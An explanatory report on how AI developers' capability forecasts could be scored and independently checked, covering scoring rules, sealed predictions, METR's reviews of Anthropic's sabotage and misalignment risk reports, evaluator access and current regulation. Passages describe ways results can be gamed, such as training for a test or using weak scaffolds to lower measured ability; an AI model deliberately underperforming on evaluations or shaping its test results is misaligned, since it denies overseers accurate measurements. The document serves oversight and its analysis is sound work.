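q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

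The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Some rules that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, unsquared, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards the forecaster for overstating their confidence.

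A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who care about their score. Reporting 90% when you believe 70% worsens the expected score by just 0.04, and a developer that wants to impress investors might gladly accept that. A long public record makes exaggeration more damaging to the developer, because the habit becomes visible over many predictions.

### Scoring a range

The simplest check on ranges is coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that forecasters should give the narrowest ranges they can while staying calibrated. Coverage alone doesn't encourage this, because a forecaster giving ten 80% ranges could reach the right coverage by making eight far too wide and two far too narrow.

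The interval score fixes this by combining width with a penalty for misses. For an 80% range it is

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside the range

The multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of a miss, which here is 2/0.2, or 10. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure width and distance in doublings. A range of 20 to 60 hours is about 1.6 doublings wide, and one of 10 to 160 hours is 4.

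| Range | Score if the result is 30 hours | Score if the result is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 hours | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 to 160 hours | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if it contains the result, and worse if it misses by much. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery found that the method with the narrowest ranges on average was not the best, even though its ranges contained 95% of results, as intended. Its average width was 3.79, compared with 4.00 for a better method, but its interval score was 10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better. It scored worse because its ranges shrank when the outcome was most uncertain.

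Judging calibration takes many results. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain only 6 of 10 outcomes. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still do that badly or worse 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence. With 30 of 50 outcomes, which is also 60%, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

But AI outcomes are not independent. Suppose five of the ten predictions depend on one advance in training and the other five on another, so that each group comes true or fails as a whole. The chance that six or fewer predictions come true is then 36%, because that is the chance that at least one group fails.

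### Results that are themselves uncertain

A score also depends on how well the test measures the model. Suppose a developer gives an 80% range of 20 to 60 hours for its next model's time horizon. The test then gives an estimate of 30 hours, with a 95% interval of 12 to 110 hours. The estimate is inside the developer's range, but the true horizon could be 15 hours or 90 hours, both of which are outside it. METR's intervals are often this wide, mainly because it has few very long tasks.

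If the interval describes where the true value probably lies on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 66% chance that the prediction was right, a 19% chance that it was too high and a 15% chance that it was too low. A rival prediction of 40 to 120 hours would look wrong but have about a 31% chance of being right. This problem is familiar in weather forecasting, where *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns that errors in observations can lead people to pick the wrong forecast as the best.

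One cautious rule counts a prediction as a hit only if the whole measured interval lies inside the predicted range, a miss if the whole interval lies outside it, and undecided otherwise. But the interval here spans a factor of nine and the developer's range a factor of three, so the interval cannot fit inside the range. With a measurement this imprecise, the rule could only score the developer's prediction as a miss or undecided.

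Predicting the published reading itself is more practical. "METR's central estimate will be between 20 and 60 hours" can be clearly right or wrong. The forecaster then has to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about the model. If the forecaster's range for the true horizon is 20 to 60 hours, and the reading has independent errors of the size in this example, the range for the reading should widen to about 14 to 86 hours. Publishing both ranges would let readers see how much of the uncertainty comes from the test.

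### Comparison with a trend

A plain trend extrapolation is the standard to beat. If METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, six months later it will be

27 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 86 hours

The trend gives 86 hours for May 2027, so a developer that predicts 86 has added nothing, even if the result is exactly 86. If it instead predicts 130 and the result is 120, its error is 0.12 doublings, compared with 0.49 for the trend, which suggests that the developer had information that the trend didn't reflect.

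A skill score expresses this comparison as one number. For scores where zero is perfect, it is

skill = 1 − forecaster's average score / trend's average score

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the trend, and a negative skill is worse than the trend. If a developer's average Brier score is 0.15 and the trend's is 0.20, the developer's skill is 0.25. Calculating the trend's Brier score requires converting its forecasts into probabilities, for example by using the size of its past errors.

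Someone also has to choose the trend's data and starting date before the result arrives, because a doubling time of seven months gives a very different baseline from one of 3.6 months. Gneiting and Raftery warn that ordinary scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. They also warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so forecasters may gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. For skill scores based on the Brier score, that gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. It is safest to rank forecasters by their ordinary scores and report skill scores alongside.

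### Predictions that depend on computing power

Many predictions about AI assume that developers will keep increasing their computing power. A conditional prediction states such an assumption openly and gives a forecast for each case, so that a wrong guess about computing power doesn't count as a wrong guess about AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this rule:

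future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If time horizons doubled every seven months in the past and compute then doubles half as often, time horizons will double every 14 months. If compute growth doesn't slow, the model predicts that AI models will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029. If it slows as OpenAI's spending projections imply, the predicted date is 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month milestone by seven years, because AI models reach it later and more of the growth happens after the slowdown.

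A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If compute growth slows and the milestone still arrives in 2029, the assumed link between compute and ability was wrong. That link is already doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not research labour, limits progress, which rules out a large speed-up from AI doing research. But METR later concluded that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, while training compute was growing no faster than before.

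A developer could use the same form to predict its next model's capabilities, with one range for a training run of the planned size and another for a run half as large. Outsiders could score the prediction only if someone they trust confirmed how much compute the run used.

### Predictions that depend on a test result

A forecast can also be conditional on a test result, which helps show what people would learn from the test. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would accelerate threefold. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

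| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption barely changed the experts' probability but more than doubled the superforecasters', so the difference between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Much of their disagreement about acceleration therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become able to do such projects. They still disagreed strongly about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, while the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close that gap.

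A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, told both groups little because many already expected it by 2027. Simple arithmetic shows why. If A is the acceleration and C the test result, then

P(A given C) ≤ P(A) / P(C)

Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the test result a 90% chance can't raise the first figure above 8.9% on seeing the result. If they had given the result only a 20% chance, the first figure could rise as high as 40%. Governments that want tests to serve as warnings should therefore choose results that people don't already expect.

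The pilot was small, and METR calls its results only suggestive. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The main question would also be hard to resolve. It depends on how much extra compute older methods would have needed to match a newer model, and a hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models are equally good. Some participants seem to have understood the terms differently.

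In a later Forecasting Research Institute study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to the models would complete three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Before seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a major outbreak caused by people in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

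The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. Major outbreaks are too rare to show whether 0.3% or 0.7% is right. But if such a trial happens, Parry and colleagues could check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as much as they said they would.

### Sealed predictions

A developer that doesn't want competitors to read its prediction can seal it with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The developer can later prove that the prediction existed when it was sealed and that nobody has changed it since.

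1. The developer writes the full prediction and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the text through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64 characters, along with the subject and a date for revealing the text.
3. On that date, it publishes the prediction and the random number.
4. Anyone can run the same function and check that the fingerprint matches.

Changing even one digit of the prediction produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. Without the random number, a competitor who knew the standard wording could guess the prediction by computing fingerprints for every time horizon from 1 to 1,000 hours and seeing which one matched.

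A developer can still seal many predictions and reveal only the best. With five yes-or-no questions there are 32 possible sets of answers, so a developer that seals all 32 is certain to have one that is entirely correct. George, a pseudonymous forum user who works in AI, built a website for sealed predictions that addresses this. It shows each prediction's subject and reveal date, publishes the text automatically on that date, and doesn't let users delete anything. A developer might not want to put secrets on such a site, since George concedes that the operator could read the predictions early. It could instead publish its own numbered list of fingerprints, under a rule that any prediction it fails to reveal on time gets the worst possible score.

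Others can't prepare for what a prediction describes while it is sealed, so a developer could also give the full text to a government or an evaluator on the day it publishes the fingerprint. Everyone else could later confirm that the recipient had received the same prediction.

### Developers who can influence the result

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The assumption holds for a weather forecaster but not for an AI developer, which can train the model for the test, choose when to release it, or put less effort into elicitation.

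Suppose a developer believes its model has a 60% chance of passing a test. If it predicts 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it first trains the model on similar tasks, raising the chance to 95%, and then predicts 95%, its expected score improves to about 0.05. It could get the same expected score by using a scaffold so weak that the chance falls to 5%, and predicting 5%. Both predictions would be honest and well calibrated, but the developer would have made the result easier to predict without understanding its model any better.

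Publishing a prediction can also change the result, for example by giving staff a target. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the chance of success 0.4 + 0.5p. Only a prediction of 80% matches the chance of success it produces, and its expected Brier score is 0.16. If the developer announces 100% instead, the chance rises to 90% and the expected score improves to 0.10, so the rule rewards overstating the chance by ten points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when predictions affect outcomes, the prediction with the best expected score is usually inaccurate. Errors above 5 to 10% were common in the paper's simulations.

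Conditional predictions partly help when a forecast can change its own outcome. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting cases both with and without distancing. A developer could likewise predict its score with and without special training for the test, or predict the level of a dangerous ability measured before it adds safeguards. But the developer still chooses which condition comes true, and can pick the one whose result it finds easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores don't guarantee honesty even then. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

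Simpler precautions can remove many of the opportunities.

| How a developer could influence the result | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Training for the test | Use private tasks, or write new ones after training ends |
| Timing a release | Tie the prediction to the end of training, and include internal models |
| Limiting elicitation | Let an outsider choose the scaffold and set a minimum budget |
| Refusing access after a disappointing result | Give the worst possible score instead of cancelling the prediction |
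| Adjusting the reported result | Have an outsider run the test |

The last precaution matters because a developer running its own tests might alter the results to fit its predictions, as Chan warns in the GovAI post on testing developers' predictions. Chan also notes that limits on what a developer knows about the tasks should still leave enough information for someone who understands the model well to predict accurately.

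An evaluator can also check whether the developer trained the model for the test by adding a second set of tasks that are equally difficult for people and that the developer learns about only after training. Suppose the developer correctly predicts that the model will score 80% on the announced test, but the model scores 55% on the unannounced one. The prediction was accurate, but the 80% probably reflected preparation for that test more than the model's general ability.

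## Who can check a developer's predictions, and what do current rules require?

To check a developer's prediction, an outsider has to see it before the result comes in, measure the finished model, and be free to publish the comparison. Several groups can do part of this, but none does all of it routinely. Laws and company policies mostly require developers to disclose what their existing models can do. The main exception is a European code of practice, whose signatories have to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. Regulators receive those estimates, but the public may see only a summary.

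### What each checker can verify

| Checker | Access needed | What it can verify | How its independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A released model and a published prediction | Scores of released models | The developer chooses what to publish and release |
| Evaluator with early access | The model, some weeks before release | Scores before the developer advertises its own | The developer can refuse access next time or restrict publication |
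| Evaluator inside the company | Forecasts, internal models, records and staff | Private predictions and results, even for models that never come out | The developer may select, pay and redact the evaluator |
| Government institute | A voluntary agreement or a legal power | The same, if its access goes far enough | It may depend on goodwill or favour its own country's companies |
| Employee | Ordinary access at work | Whether public and private forecasts agree | Fear of losing a job or shares |

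Anyone can test a released model, and Kinniment and colleagues used only public models for their November survey. But outsiders can't check a prediction that a company kept private, or tell when an internal model first had an ability.

Evaluators with early access learn more. METR's list of updates includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. But contracts can limit what such evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, describes one contract that requires evaluators to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information. If a prediction is confidential, a clause like this could stop an evaluator from reporting that it was wrong.

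Evaluators inside a company can compare private forecasts with internal results but may not be able to run the tests themselves. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models during its eleven weeks there. METR could question Anthropic's analysis of the scores but couldn't repeat the tests.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for funding, but they often need their cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements, so a company can decline. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, but confidentiality rules can prevent it from publishing what it learns.

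Employees may know that a public forecast differs from the private one, but they can lose money by speaking out. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that, until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. California's AI safety law, SB 53, now protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. But a company that privately expected a benchmark score of 90% and publicly predicted 70% probably wouldn't have broken the law or endangered anyone, so an employee who revealed the difference might have no protection.

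### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviews of these reports are the best public record of how outsiders check a developer's private evidence.

The first was a 2025 pilot on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, an internal critique, written answers and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's argument, six of them significant. Anthropic fixed some of these before the final version, which lists 12 problems, three of them significant.

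METR thought Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic tell readers more about one of them. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used for Opus 4. METR also questioned a claim about the model's abilities. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but METR thought that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable at many hour-long software tasks.

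METR was more critical of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

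The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out, that could mean anything from 0% to 50%, which is too wide a range to establish that a risk is very low. The answers are also almost impossible to score. An employee who meant 1% and one who meant 49% would have ticked the same box, but if the model didn't reach the threshold, the first should get a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second 0.24.

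Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage low answers. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their own work, given the results of its 2025 trial with programmers.

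Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the high answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose three of the five had misread the question, and so had three of the 11 who gave low answers. Correcting all six mistakes would leave five high answers, but correcting only the three mistaken high answers would leave two.

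One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published one review of the original report and another that allowed for the correction. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Reviewing both versions preserves a record of what the company first claimed.

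METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published evidence did not justify it, and a score based only on the outcome would not show that.

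METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. This objection looked stronger by November, when METR found in a separate assessment that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

METR disagreed more clearly with Anthropic over the August 2026 report. Anthropic wrote that month that it didn't believe its models had reached its early warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

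These reviews were slow relative to AI progress. METR began work on the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, and METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 16 weeks.

A second review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk of misaligned behaviour. The reviewers disclose that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also had a veto over the February review but did not use it. It let METR say publicly that the February review was under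 way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared.

An unused veto is weak evidence of independence, because the company may have had little to hide. When METR measured how much Anthropic's research had accelerated, a more commercially sensitive subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The risk reports contain few forecasts. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, and METR agreed. This conditional prediction excluded models different enough to fall outside that scope, where surprises are most likely. The February survey covered the next three months, but only what people might get an existing model to do. The August report also has a forward-looking part, which thezvi discusses. METR's list of updates contains no review that scores an earlier forecast against the result.

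### Payment and the right to publish

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

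Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
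| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the first level, an evaluator would need Anthropic's agreement to report a failed prediction. At the other two, the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It is less clear whether a wrong forecast of a benchmark score would count as any of these.

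Measures that protect secrets can make checking harder. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. The Reuters investigation reports that companies have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Such a rule would make leaks less likely, but no evaluator could compare several developers' private predictions.

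Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with a large contract may worry about losing it, even if the company never mentions the possibility.

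METR takes no fee from developers, but KSL reports that METR also uses their free model access for its own research and engineering. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to lose the free access. But it couldn't buy access to a company's internal forecasts.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but concedes the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't choose a different regulator's staff.

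### What the law requires about future abilities

| Rule | Required disclosure about future abilities | Who receives it | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model will reach "high-impact capabilities" | European Commission | Trade secrets, though the Commission lists the models publicly |
| EU code of practice | When the company expects to exceed the highest risk tier it has reached | The EU's AI Office | The full text, since any public version can be a summary |
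| California's SB 53 | No specific duty | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific duty | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US federal law | No specific duty | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will have high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will cross this threshold. The notice shows that the model will be large, but not which tasks it will be able to do.

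The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Each signatory must divide serious risks into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model beyond the highest tier already reached.

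The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on joint forecasts, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This is a duty to predict capabilities, but it is weak because each company defines its own tiers, and a range such as "2027 to 2032" can't be scored properly without a probability. The code requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year, but not to compare earlier estimates with what happened.

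Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also requires independent outside testing of the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code therefore gives outsiders a role in measuring results but not in checking predictions.

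California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concerns what models can do now. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new leading model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and any part outside evaluators played in it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

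SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to forecasts. A developer might break the law by publicly calling a dangerous ability unlikely while privately expecting it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake should be safe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require developers to predict what their next models will be able to do.

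The US government came closer to requiring advance notice under President Biden. In a 2023 executive order, he told developers of powerful models to report planned training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on very large training runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. Companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge could help outsiders check results, but it doesn't oblige a company to make a prediction.

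### The companies' own frameworks

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff had to make informal forecasts of whether more training and better elicitation would improve a model's test results before the next full round of tests. The company didn't have to publish numbers. The February 2026 version has no explicit forecasting step. It relies on regular risk reports, which need outside review only in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Readers can use the roadmap to check whether the company completed its planned safety work on time, but not to check its predictions about its models' abilities.

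OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards for "high" abilities before release and for "critical" ones during development. The company therefore has to anticipate critical abilities before training ends. It promises to publish test results for major releases, but not forecasts. It also commits to outside evaluation when it decides a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

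The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early warning tests. The company sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches it. Choosing that threshold requires a forecast of how much models will improve between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours and the company tests every three months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold between tests, so the company should set the alert at about 22 hours or lower. If it assumes horizons double every seven months, it will set the alert at about 30 hours, and a model just below that could pass the dangerous level before the next test.

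Outsiders could check such a forecast if Google published the assumed growth rate alongside each threshold, but the framework doesn't require this. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards don't address, but a prediction would warn them earlier.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require much of the outside checking. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

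These main measures do not include a duty to publish capability predictions, but some would depend on predictions. To block a training run in advance, the government would need a forecast of what the model could do, and would want to know how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts had been.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so the 60-day waiting period should give evaluators enough time to compare the results with the developer's forecasts and investigate any large errors. A comparison during the wait would be more useful than one published months later, because the model would not yet have helped to build its successor. The law would still have to define "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait if it chose its own measure.

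### What a routine check still lacks

None of these laws or frameworks requires a developer to file numerical predictions of test results before it trains a model. The EU's timeline estimates are the closest substitute. The AI Office could make them more useful by asking for probabilities, keeping every version and having outsiders test whether a model has reached the next tier. Without outside testing, a company could make its estimate look accurate by deciding for itself when its model had reached that tier.

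Before anyone knows the result of the comparison, evaluators also need permission to publish it. METR had no such guarantee when it saw Anthropic's forecasts. An agreement to publish at least a summary, such as "seven of the ten 80% ranges contained the result", would let the company protect its secrets without hiding a poor record.

Comparing developers would require either one evaluator with access to several of them or several evaluators who ask the same questions and publish their results in the same form. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators can see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay them. An evaluator may receive a prediction in January and have to wait until autumn to test the model, so its funding and access need to last until then, even if the developer disliked its previous report.
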